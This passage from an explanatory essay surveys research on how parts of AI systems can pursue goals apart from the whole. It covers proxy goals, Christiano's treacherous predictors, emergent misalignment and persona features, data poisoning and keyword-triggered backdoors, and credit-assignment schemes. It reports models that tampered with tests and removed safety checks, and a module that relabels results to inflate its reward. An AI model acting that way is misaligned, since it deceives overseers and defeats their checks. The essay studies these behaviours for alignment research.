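and the developers train the two weights, starting from zero, until red doors score 1. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its signal, so *w_r* grows three times as fast as *w_d*. Training stops at *w_d* = 0.1 and *w_r* = 0.3, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1. A blue door now scores 0.1 and a red fire extinguisher scores 0.9.

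Throughout training, both weights were adjusted to reduce the same loss. That loss is now zero, so more training in the same mazes would change nothing. But outside those mazes, the detectors give conflicting outputs, and the wrong one determines the system's behavior.

This reply addresses the second gap less well than the first. On its own, the maze network goes to red things and has no further goal from which its red detector could diverge. Such a goal would have to come from the delivery robot or some other part of the network that keeps track of parcels. Joint training therefore does not reward a module for harming the whole, but it allows parts that agreed on every training case to favor different actions later.

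As a further reason to expect proxies, Hubinger and colleagues argue that networks may become competent at pursuing proxies first and then "possibly" become better aligned. Training adjusts each parameter to improve the score given the current state of all the others, so a new piece of processing will develop only if it is useful alongside what the network can already do. A network pursuing a proxy has to model how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the base objective itself, it may also have to model how the proxy affects that objective, and this second model is useless before the first exists. Hubinger and colleagues describe the argument as informal, and it assumes that a network's processing divides neatly into these two models.

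More varied training cases would help, and including blue doors would have corrected the maze network. But a network might behave well throughout training because it has worked out that it is being trained. Demski and Garrabrant use a puzzle to show why testing can't rule this out. Someone wants a program that only ever prints 1, but she can't read the code. Some programs of a given length print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. The longest such delay grows with the program's length faster than any computable function, so for all but very short programs, she would have to see an impractically large number of 1s to be certain. This shows that testing can't give certainty in the worst case, but not that training is likely to find such a program.

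### Modules with their own training

Unlike joint training, separate training gives a part a local score, such as the accuracy of the critic's estimates in the actor and critic design. This can be an advantage. For example, the delivery robot might have a module that estimates journey times and a planner that packs too many deliveries into an hour. If the engineer trains them together on late deliveries alone, the estimator may learn to add ten minutes to every journey to make up for the planner's fault, which would mislead anyone who read its estimates. If she trains the estimator separately on accuracy, adding the ten minutes will lower its score. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about a system in which a hand-written search relies on a learned predictor of reward. Training the predictor directly selects it for good predictions, even where a bad prediction would have led to good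 behaviour. They add that its predictions could still be wrong in situations unlike the training cases.

Developers can also combine the two methods by adding an *auxiliary loss*, a second score that part of the network must satisfy. The total loss might be *L*_task + λ*L*_aux, where λ is the weight of the second score. Suppose the task loss for a shared parameter θ is θ² and the auxiliary loss is (θ − 1)². Training on the task alone would put θ at 0. With λ = 0.5, training puts it at one third, which is slightly worse for the task. If the auxiliary loss trains a network to predict its next camera image, this compromise may be worthwhile because the network learns to see sooner. The part would diverge only if improving its second score set back the system's own goals.

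Developers sometimes set parts of a system against each other on purpose. A generative adversarial network contains one network that produces fake images and another that is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by exploiting the other's weaknesses. Demski and Garrabrant point out that training can fail if either becomes too strong, because the weaker network then gets no useful signal. They would prefer designs that don't rely on the parts being evenly matched.

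### Predictors that contain agents

In the 2016 essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a powerful enough predictor could contain hypotheses with goals of their own, even if it was trained only to predict.

His argument concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computer program. It discards those that don't reproduce the data so far and gives each of the rest a weight of

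$$2^{-\ell}$$

where ℓ is the program's length in bits. AIXI, an idealised agent that Demski and Garrabrant use to illustrate standard theories of rational action, weights possible environments in the same way. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of those universes. Those beings could work out that predictors elsewhere are using simulations like theirs as hypotheses. If they wanted to influence the worlds that contain the predictors, they could arrange for some easily located part of their own universe to match the data that a predictor is seeing. Once the predictor relied on this program for an important decision, they would supply a false prediction.

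Until that moment, the treacherous program would have predicted everything correctly, so no evidence could count against it, and its weight relative to an honest program would depend only on their lengths. At ten bits longer, it would have 1/1,024 of the honest program's weight and hardly affect the prediction, but at ten bits shorter it would have 1,024 times the weight and largely determine the prediction. Christiano thought it might well be shorter, because an honest program has to specify both our universe and where in it the data come from, whereas the simulated beings could concentrate on places where predictions matter.

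Critics have disputed several steps of the argument. The beings would have to identify which predictors exist and what they are predicting, and perhaps reason about computers much larger than their own universe could support. Nobody knows the relevant program lengths, and a difference of a few dozen bits either way would decide whether the argument works.

The possible damage also has a limit. An honest program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so the predictor always gives the actual data a total probability of at least 2^−ℓ. This total at least halves each time the predictor gives less than a 50% chance to what happens, so the predictor can make at most ℓ such mistakes. After each one, the programs responsible lose their influence. But ℓ might be in the thousands, and a single mistake could be enough to cause serious harm. Demski and Garrabrant make this point about treacherous programs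 in general, whose errors may come wherever they do the most harm.

A more practical objection is that no real predictor works this way. The ideal predictor would need unlimited computing power, and training a network doesn't involve running every short program. Simulating a universe to predict the next word would be extremely wasteful. Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure for fast computation to discourage learned searches of any kind, though they think it might also favour proxy goals in those that do arise.

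Hubinger and colleagues suggest a more modest version of the argument, without simulated universes, in which predicting people may require something like human judgement, including motives, inside the predictor. For example, to continue a con artist's letter convincingly, a language model may need to represent what he is trying to get. It can represent his aim without sharing it, as a detective does. But a language model's predictions are also its output, so if it continues the letter as the con artist would, the recipient may be defrauded.

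### Eurisko and CoinRun

The clearest early example of a part diverging from the whole comes from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It used rules of thumb to look for interesting concepts and new rules. Each rule had a worth score, which rose when the rule helped make a valuable discovery. One of the first rules the program created soon reached nearly the highest possible score. Lenat found that it waited for other rules to discover something valuable and then added its own name to the list of discoverers.

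This rule in Eurisko scored well on a local measure that didn't reflect how useless it was to the program. But it didn't pursue an aim of its own. It had no representation of its own worth, and if Lenat had changed the scoring so that claiming credit lowered a rule's worth, it would presumably have kept claiming credit until the program dropped it. Eurisko also didn't train its rules together on a common loss, so it isn't a counterexample to the argument from joint training.

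CoinRun is closer to the red doors. In this video game, the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The network still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It did this much less when the researchers had put the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels.

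Their result was important at the time because it showed in a trained network what others had only imagined. But it concerns the gap between a whole network and its base objective. It also doesn't establish that the network aimed to reach the end of the level, since a learned habit of moving right would look much the same. Telling the two apart would require looking inside the network or changing what moving right achieves.

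### A planner inside a network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible, so planning ahead helps. The network's developers gave it no planning procedure and no model of the game, only rewards over 250 million moves.

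The network keeps 32 numbers for each square of the grid at each of three layers. Bush and colleagues trained probes to read from these numbers whether the player would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Other probes read whether a box would leave the square, and which way. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers could see the network extend a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target, and replace a route that turned out to be blocked. When they forced the player to stand still for the first five moves, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

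A network might represent such routes without using them, so the researchers altered the representations to see whether its behavior changed. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player, and 200 with a short and a long path for a box. The network normally took the short path. On that path, they added the pattern that the probes associated with "never" to the network's numbers, and they also added a pattern pointing onto the long path. For comparison, they did the same with patterns from untrained probes. The table gives the share of levels that the network then solved by the long path.

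| Layer altered | Player's path, trained probe | Player's path, untrained probe | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers did to the network roughly what the café owner did to Otto. Results varied widely between untrained probes, but the trained ones did better at every layer.

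This is good evidence that training alone can put a planner inside a network. The planner represents outcomes and revises its plans, which is most of what a part needs to pursue its own aim. Its goal doesn't diverge, because it plans to put boxes on targets, which is what the training rewarded. But the experiment makes it more plausible that training could produce a planner with the wrong objective.

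### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of narrow training could broadly change a language model's behavior. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they gave the already trained model a little more training, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, which they called *emergent misalignment*.

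The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise when the team trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The teaching examples contained much the same code, so the effect seemed to depend on the intention that the answers implied.

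Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) then reproduced the effect in much smaller models, with training data such as bad medical advice. Some models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. Turner's team also looked for the smallest change that would work. Instead of altering a model's own parameters, they trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that developers add to a model. They still got broad misalignment from an adapter of the simplest kind, called rank one, at a single place in the network. If *W* is the table of weights there and *x* is the input that reaches it, the adapter changes the output to

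$$Wx + s\,(a \cdot x)\,b$$

where *a* and *b* are lists of numbers fixed by training and *s* is a constant. The adapter measures how strongly one pattern, *a*, is present in the input and adds a proportional amount of another pattern, *b*. In a table with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it has 10,240 numbers, compared with more than 26 million in the table itself.

### Persona features

Such a small change could hardly contain instructions for misbehaving on every subject, so researchers have looked for something in the model that it might activate. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased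 most, then turned each one up in the original model to see its effect.

Ten features strongly affected misalignment. The one with the largest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original model give malicious answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. It produced more recommendations to break the law but not more factual errors. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, and one of these could produce factual errors.

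Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to represent many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. If the model is then trained to give bad advice, strengthening a character who gives bad advice is an effective way to reduce the loss, but it also strengthens the character's other traits. Some models that could reason in writing before answering mentioned a "bad boy persona". In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in four other models by strengthening single features. To trace the characters to their sources, they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found stories about villains and domination.

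Nadaf tested whether the structure involved in misalignment exists before the bad training. He had a model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. He used the differences in its internal activity to identify a few directions, which were largely shared across four unrelated subjects. When he removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. When he added the directions to a model that had never had the bad training, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

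These effects are large, but they come from one model. The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have blocked the learning itself, not just its spread. Nadaf also could not reproduce Betley's striking contrast between training on insecure code and training on the same code presented for teaching. In Nadaf's fine-tuned models, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

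### Doubts about the persona account

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that talk of personas makes an ordinary effect look mysterious. They fine-tuned six models on various harmful datasets and asked each model 822 questions that allowed a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each question was to the training data in the model's internal activity. The closer it was, the more harmful the later answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that a model's activity before narrow training predicts how well aligned its answers will be afterwards.

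When Li and colleagues instead instructed models to be evil, distance from the training data made no difference. So a fine-tuned model doesn't behave like a model playing a villain, which should be villainous on every subject. They also found that rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by about half on average. The internal direction associated with misalignment sometimes differed between models. When they identified this direction in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

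The two accounts may be compatible, since fine-tuning could strengthen a villainous character more for questions that resemble the training data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes another proposal, by Anna Soligo and colleagues, that training produces a broadly misaligned model more easily than a narrowly misaligned one.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with a rank-one adapter, alternating between risky and safe financial advice. The model became misaligned, as before, then seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice and to resist a second round of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched their lengths, they could misalign the recovered model again. A sudden turn in the adapter's parameters, which Turner's team had linked to the onset of misalignment,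 appeared only in the first round of training. Wang and colleagues had also reported a rapid recovery in a different model, after 120 examples of secure code, and their result would be worth checking for the same flaw.

### Whether an adapter or a feature has a goal

A rank-one adapter does not have a goal. Its formula does not include the effects of the model's answers, so it would add the same pattern to the model's activity whether an answer harmed someone or amused them. Like a thermostat, it fails the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed unless one counts the process that produced it. A persona feature does not have a goal either. It may represent a character who has aims, but the feature only makes the model more likely to speak as that character would.

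The adapter changes the behaviour of the rest of the model, which generates the plan for robbing a bank and could already do so before anyone attached the adapter. In this respect the adapter resembles imprinted genes, which in Spurrett's view change a person's preferences without building a subagent.

It is therefore unclear whether the adapter diverges from the system. It promotes outcomes that the original model would have opposed. But if it has changed the goals of the model as a whole, those outcomes are now among the model's own goals, and the adapter's goals don't differ from them. The same thing happened with the Twitter user who came to care about her score. One can then call the adapter divergent only by comparing it with the original model, or with what the model's developers and users want.

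An adapter can also benefit an outsider without having a goal. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could poison a model's training data with errors that look innocent. In their experiments, misalignment appeared only once a quarter of the examples contained subtly wrong health advice, though the toxic persona feature became more active at 5%. A company that sold supplements could in principle supply an adapter trained on such advice, and the adapter would benefit the company as the false address benefited the café. *Knowingly Wrong* also cites experiments by Dubiński and colleagues on models that are misaligned only when certain keywords appear. A general test might miss this kind of misalignment.

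Even the model as a whole may not have acquired a new goal. Most of these experiments score single answers to single questions, and a suggestion to start a Ponzi scheme doesn't show that a model is trying to cause fraud. Some of the OpenAI results come closer to showing a goal. Wang and colleagues tested models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. These models gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but they were more likely than others to remove safety checks that stood in the way of a task. To find out whether such a model has a goal of removing the checks, researchers could block the method it used and see whether it finds another. They could then remove the adapter or turn down the feature and see whether the attempts stop.

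## What makes parts serve the whole

A part can serve the whole system even if its own goal is narrower. In the actor-critic design, the critic is trained only to make accurate estimates, and those estimates help the system earn more reward. A driving gene also succeeds by a local measure, but its success harms the animals that carry it. Anyone designing a system with many parts would like to know in advance whether a local measure will help or harm the whole.

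### The alignment condition

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, studied networks in which a separate program controls each router and decides where to send its traffic. They wanted each program to help the whole network by pursuing its own reward. Their condition is that a change by one part, while the others stay as they are, raises that part's reward if and only if it raises the system's value. Let *G* be the system's value, *gᵢ* the reward of part *i*, *zᵢ* its action and *z₋ᵢ* the actions of all the other parts. Then for any alternative action *zᵢ′*,

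$$g_i(z_i', z_{-i}) > g_i(z_i, z_{-i}) \iff G(z_i', z_{-i}) > G(z_i, z_{-i})$$

This can fail to hold even when the parts' rewards add up to the system's value, as Wolpert and Tumer show with a traffic example. Six drivers travel between two towns by either of two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which delays each driver by 10 units for every driver on it, and a wide stretch, which delays each driver by 50 units plus 1 for every driver on it. The narrow stretch comes first on one route and last on the other. With three drivers on each route, every driver's total delay is 30 + 53 = 83 units.

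Someone then builds a road from the end of the first narrow stretch to the start of the second, at a cost of 10 plus 1 for each driver on it. A driver who switches to the new road lowers his cost by 2, to 30 + 11 + 40 = 81. But he adds 10 to the cost of each of the three drivers already on the second narrow stretch, and takes only 1 off the cost of each of the two he left on his old route, so the total for all six rises by 26. Other drivers have the same reason to switch, and the traffic settles with two drivers on each of the three routes, at a cost of 92 each. In this example of Braess' paradox, each driver who switches lowers his own cost but raises the system's, even though the system's cost is the sum of the drivers' costs.

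A weaker condition is that any change that benefits every part at once must also benefit the system. The drivers meet it, since anything that lowered all six costs would lower the total. But each driver who switched was considering a change that benefited only that driver. According to *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, also by Wolpert and Tumer, a system can meet this weaker condition and still quickly reach its lowest value.

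### The difference reward

One way to satisfy the full condition is to pay each part the system's value minus the value the system would have had if that part had taken some fixed default action *cᵢ*:

$$D_i(z) = G(z_i, z_{-i}) - G(c_i, z_{-i})$$

If the part switches from *zᵢ* to *zᵢ′*, the second term stays the same, because it contains the default instead of the part's actual action. The change in reward is therefore

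$$D_i(z_i', z_{-i}) - D_i(z_i, z_{-i}) = G(z_i', z_{-i}) - G(z_i, z_{-i})$$

The part gains or loses exactly what the system does. Tumer and Wolpert note in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that this is true whatever default the designer picks. The new road would have cost a driver charged in this way 26 more instead of 2 less.

Suppose a research assistant has two modules, and each can search either source A, worth 10 to the system, or source B, worth 6. If both search the same source, the second search adds nothing. The designer could reward each module with the value of the source it searches, or give it the difference reward with "search nothing" as the default.

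| First module | Second module | System's value | Paid the source's value | Paid the difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 |
| A | B | 16 | 10 and 6 | 10 and 6 |
| B | A | 16 | 6 and 10 | 6 and 10 |
| B | B | 6 | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

If each module's reward is the value of the source it searches, it always does better with A, so both search A and the system gets 10. Under the difference reward, a module gets nothing for duplicating the other's search. If one is searching A, the other gets 6 for searching B, so the system gets 16 without either module needing the system's success as a goal.

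The designer might instead split the 10 between modules that both search A. That would work here, because a module getting 5 at A would get 6 by switching to B. But if B were worth only 4, both modules would stay at A, and the system would get 10 instead of 14. The difference reward would still send one of them to B.

Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea in simulated networks. Their routers learned from an approximate difference reward, while the comparison routers sent packets along the lowest-cost path for those packets. The comparison routers had better information about traffic, but their routing cost per packet was up to 32% higher. The learning routers also almost always avoided Braess' paradox.

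### Learning from the reward

Rewarding every part with the value of the whole system is simpler and also satisfies the condition, but a part in a large system can hardly detect the effect of its own action. Suppose 1,000 modules each choose at random whether to add one unit to the system's value. The other 999 choices make the total vary by about 16 units (one standard deviation), so a module would have to try each of its actions about 2,000 times before the effect of its own unit was twice the standard error. Under the difference reward, the other modules' contributions cancel, so the module would receive exactly 1 or 0. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this property of a reward its *learnability* and treats it as separate from alignment.

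Tumer and Wolpert tried both kinds of reward on a problem with faulty sensors. Each program decided whether to include one sensor in a group, and the aim was for the chosen sensors' errors to cancel out. Programs rewarded with the system's value learned poorly. The most successful reward replaced the fixed default with an average over the actions the program could have taken. With 1,000 sensors, it did up to twenty times better than a simple search. With the fixed default, results improved only about as fast as those of random choice as the number of sensors grew.

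The condition also doesn't cover changes that several parts would have to make together. Suppose two modules exchange messages in an old format, which is worth 10 to the system. A new format would be worth 12, but messages are useless if the formats differ. If either module switched alone, the value would fall to zero, so the difference reward leads both to keep the old format. Simultaneous changes can also go wrong. If both research modules start at A and switch at the same time, both end up at B, and the system gets 6.

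### Markets

To give each part a difference reward, a designer has to work out what the system would have achieved without that part's action. A market could avoid this calculation by letting the parts pay one another.

In the 1980s, John Holland designed a system of simple rules that bid for the chance to act. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014) explains that Holland named his payment scheme the *bucket brigade*, after a line of firefighters passing water. A rule that wins pays its bid to the rule that acted before it and collects the bid of the rule that acts next. A rule that only prepares for a later success can therefore earn something from it.

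For example, suppose one rule fetches a key, a second opens a door and a third picks up a prize worth 100. Each starts with 100 units of money and bids a tenth of what it has. On the first run, the third rule pays 10 and receives 100, while the others break even. On the second run, the third rule bids 19, so the second rule makes a profit of 9. On the third run, the second rule bids 10.9, so the first rule makes a profit of 0.9.

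Holland's scheme was weak because many rules could be active at once and share a reward. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that a rule could profit by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action did harm. If a second rule joins the one that earns the prize and reduces the prize from 100 to 60, the second rule still gets half, 30, and will thrive if it bids less than that. Baum and Durdanovic found the same lack of ownership in Eurisko, where a rule could get itself credited with other rules' discoveries.

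Another problem, according to *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, is that Holland's rules could create money from nothing. Jürgen Schmidhuber later designed a market that conserved money, but in one version agents could still steal it from each other and spend it on things that didn't help the system.

*Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) proposed the Hayek Machine, which also enforces property rights. Its agents are small programs, each with its own wealth. At every step they bid for ownership of the whole world, meaning the right to act on it. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, and collects any reward that follows, along with the next winner's bid. An owner can keep the world by outbidding the others, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves, and the system removes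 agents that have lost their starting capital.

When one agent pays another, their combined wealth stays the same. A small tax on computation reduces the agents' total wealth, and only rewards from the world increase it. Agents that accept bad trades go broke. Baum and Durdanovic conclude that if the existing agents accept only profitable trades, a new agent can make money only by increasing the whole system's reward from the world.

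They tested the machine on a puzzle in which it had to copy a stack of coloured blocks, moving one block at a time, and earned a reward only for a complete copy. It learned to solve almost all random puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high, while the competing learning methods managed at most eight. They then deliberately broke the rules of the market. When they chose each winner at random, so that a higher bid made winning more likely but not certain, the machine never solved puzzles of more than six blocks. When they allowed a way to create money, the agents learned to use it and left the hard puzzles unsolved.

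### A theorem about auctions

Baum's argument does not show that the agents will learn to bid correctly. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chang, Kaushik and colleagues proved a result about a similar market that uses a *Vickrey auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder with a fixed valuation can do no better than bid that valuation, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. The only additional auctions it could win by bidding more are those where it would pay more than the prize was worth.

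Each agent in their market can perform one operation. If it wins at time *t*, its profit is

$$U_t = r_t + \gamma\, b_{t+1} - p_t$$

where *r* is the reward from the environment, *b* is the highest bid in the next auction, *p* is the second-highest bid in the current one, and γ discounts later income. The correct bid is the total reward the system could expect if this agent acted now and the best agents acted afterwards. If every agent bids this amount, the highest bidder is always the one that should act.

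The buyer pays the second-highest bid, but the previous owner receives the highest. If the top bids are 50 and 5, the buyer pays 5 and the previous owner receives 50, so the market creates 45 units of money. Earlier agents could then learn to steer towards a situation only because someone overbids there. Chang and colleagues prevent this by giving every agent a clone that performs the same operation. An agent and its clone have the same valuation and should make the same bid, so the top two bids match and money is conserved. They prove that in this cloned market, everyone bidding correctly is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no agent could gain by changing its bid alone.

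But there can be other equilibria. Chang and colleagues describe two agents whose actions are worth 1 and 2. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to win something worth 2, so it has no reason to bid more, and the worse agent keeps control. Chang and colleagues added clones partly to put pressure on such agents. But a clone would also have to pay 100 to win, so clones don't remove this equilibrium. They can only make agents less likely to learn to bid this way.

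The clones helped in small experiments. One used a corridor where only reaching the right-hand end brought a reward. Markets without clones failed to find the best policy, which was to keep moving right. Cloned agents found it fastest when the seller also received exactly what the buyer paid. In a version without this rule, the agent for moving left outbid the agent for moving right, even with clones.

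### Subagents that gain by combining

The designs so far start with a goal for the system and fit the parts' rewards to it. Lee and colleagues approach the problem from the other direction, starting with subagents that already have preferences and asking when all of them would gain by combining. Under their multiplication rule, subagent *i*, with probabilities *Pᵢ*, gains whatever the combined distribution *P* adds to the expected logarithm of those probabilities:

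$$\Delta_i = \sum_o P(o)\log P_i(o) - \sum_o P_i(o)\log P_i(o)$$

Once there are three possible outcomes, two different subagents can both gain if they agree strongly enough. Suppose a meal planner contains two equally weighted subagents that both favour a home-cooked curry. The table shows one case where both gain and one where both lose.

| | Curry | Pizza | Salad | Gain for each subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
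| *Strong agreement* | | | | |
| First subagent | 90% | 9% | 1% | |
| Second subagent | 90% | 1% | 9% | |
| Combined | 93.8% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.04 |
| *Weaker agreement* | | | | |
| First subagent | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Second subagent | 60% | 10% | 30% | |
| Combined | 63.4% | 18.3% | 18.3% | −0.07 |

In both cases, combining makes the shared favourite more likely, but also each subagent's least favourite dish. In the second case, the harm outweighs the benefit. Lee and colleagues prove that when the probabilities are averaged instead of multiplied, no subagent can gain unless another loses. They compare averaging to choosing a dictator at random. They also prove that for some sets of subagents, no choice of positive weights would benefit them all.

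The theory depends on treating a part's predictions as its preferences. This is natural for a part whose output causes the outcome, as when the planner orders the dish it rates most likely, but odd for a module that only forecasts the weather. Under the theory, such a module would gain whenever it confidently forecast rain and rain fell.

Even if the preferences are real, subagents can agree with each other without serving the person who uses the system. If both subagents favoured pizza at 90%, both would gain from combining, and the dieter would get more pizza. The condition concerns whether subagents gain from forming a coalition, whereas Wolpert and Tumer's concerns whether they advance a goal that someone has specified.

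Lee and colleagues also use their theory to explain the *Waluigi effect*, named after a villainous double of the video game character Luigi, in which training a language model to be helpful is said to make the opposite behaviour easier to elicit. They prove that if training gives more weight to a helpful component but barely changes the model's overall behaviour, and no other component on the helpful side loses weight, then an opposing component must gain weight to offset it. They also prove that, for the same small change to the model, bringing out the opposing component and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening the helpful component alone. These results are approximations for small changes, and Lee and colleagues accept that their components need not match any circuit or persona in a real model.

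### One member with other aims

The difference reward can align a part only if the part responds to it. If one of the two research modules always searches A regardless of its reward, the other will search B, and the system will still get 16. But if one module always copied the other's choice, the system would get at most 10. The copying module's reward would always be zero, which wouldn't change its behaviour but would help a designer identify the module.

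Someone outside the system may also offer a part extra reward to act differently. Suppose one module is searching source B, the other is searching source A, and B's owner offers the second module extra reward to switch to B. The switch would reduce the system's value from 16 to 6 and the module's difference reward from 10 to 0, so the owner would have to offer more than 10. If the designer had instead rewarded the module with the value of its source, any offer above 4 would have been enough. Under a difference reward, a bribe has to exceed the damage it does to the system. This doesn't protect the dieter from the takeaway chain, though, because the developer sets the app's reward and can accept the chain's money directly.

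In the Hayek Machine, property rights and limited wealth restrict the harm a rogue agent can do. An agent with 50 units that loses 10 each time it buys control and misuses it can do so only five times. The overbidder in Chang and colleagues' example pays nothing, so it could continue indefinitely.

Multiplying probabilities gives a single extreme subagent much more influence than averaging them does. Suppose ten subagents with equal weights choose between two actions, and nine of them give the safe one a probability of 90%. If the tenth gives it one in a million, the combined probability falls to about 64%, compared with 81% under averaging. If the tenth gives it one in a trillion, the combined probability falls to about 31%, while the average stays at 81%. The same sensitivity would let one cautious subagent block an action that the other nine favoured, so whether multiplying makes the system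 safer depends on which subagent is extreme.

### Co-regulation

When one of the parts is a person, nobody can simply assign her a reward. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that alignment is then a property of the whole system of person and AI, and that its designers should aim for *co-regulation*, in which the two constrain each other. The person would remain responsible for goals and value judgements, and the AI would contribute pattern recognition and rapid inference. They recommend that systems show where information came from, signal uncertainty, and prompt users to check when the stakes are high. Otto might not have been misled if the notebook entry for 43rd Street had shown who wrote it.

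They suggest two ways to measure how closely a person and an AI are coupled. One is the *mutual information* between their decisions over time, meaning how much one set of decisions reveals about the other. The other is how far the person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. Neither measures alignment. Suppose an app recommends each of two dishes to a dieter half the time. If she always follows it, the mutual information is one bit per meal, whether the app is choosing the healthier dish or the more profitable one. It is also one bit if she always picks the other dish. The second measure would detect that she was rejecting the advice, but if she always followed it, the result would be the same for a good app and a bad one.

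A framework that Gutoreva and colleagues cite comes closer to a test. It separates how often a person relies on an AI from whether she relies on it in the right cases. If an app's advice is better than a dieter's own judgement on half of all days, she might follow it on half the days and still choose the wrong half. An investigator could measure both kinds of error by comparing her choices, the app's advice and the results. This would require a standard for a good result, which the idea of co-regulation doesn't supply. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their own framework and that how to measure its main concepts remains an open problem.

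Another test, based on the difference reward, is to compare how well the person does with the AI and without it. The result depends on what "without it" means. Suppose the dieter cooked 12 healthy dinners a month before she had the app. She now cooks 14 with it, but she has got out of the habit of planning and would manage only 6 if it disappeared. The app adds 8 dinners a month compared with what she could do alone today, but only 2 compared with what she did before. If a developer rewarded the app by the first measure, it could increase its reward by making her less capable.

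This breaks the derivation of the difference reward, which assumed that a part's action can't affect the second term. Wolpert and Tumer handle such side effects by holding fixed everything the part's action influences, which here includes the dieter's skill. A fixed baseline, such as her record before she installed the app, would satisfy the condition if nothing else in her life had changed. A better baseline might come from similar people who never used the app. Gutoreva and colleagues warn about this kind of skill loss, and measuring it would provide a test that their proposal could fail.

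### Goals, credit and the measure

Each of these remedies aligns the parts with some goal, so a mistake in that goal spreads to every part. If a developer defines the system's value as a takeaway chain's sales, the difference reward will make every module better at serving the chain. The Hayek Machine's agents cooperate to earn the external reward, even if the designer has chosen it badly. Pooling doesn't require a goal specified in advance, but it offers no independent standard for judging the resulting preferences. The person in a co-regulated system can supply a standard, unless the AI has already changed what she wants, as Twitter's scores did for the user who joined to understand people.

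Credit must also go to the parts that earned it. In a large system this may be possible only roughly, because one action can affect many others. Wolpert and Tumer describe their estimate of these effects as "rather poor", but their routers still did better than the alternative. A market divides the work of assigning credit among the parts, but only if every reward has an owner and payments neither create money nor lose much of it. When Baum and Durdanovic let money drain away too quickly, the economy collapsed, leaving agents that behaved almost at random.

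Finally, a designer rewards parts according to a measurement of the system's value, which can differ from the true value. Suppose that the two research modules label their own results, and the designer counts sources by label. If both search A, one can relabel its copy "C" and receive a difference reward of 10, more than the 6 it would get by actually searching B. The measured value is then 20, but the true value is 10. The derivation still holds for the measured value, so the reward encourages the deception. The designer could prevent this by checking the contents of each source, if the modules can't alter the check.

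Suppressor genes don't have this problem, because they spread when a driving gene actually reduces the number of offspring its carriers have, and nobody has to measure the loss. The dieter has to measure her weight, and if the app also records what she eats, she would do better to use scales it can't adjust.
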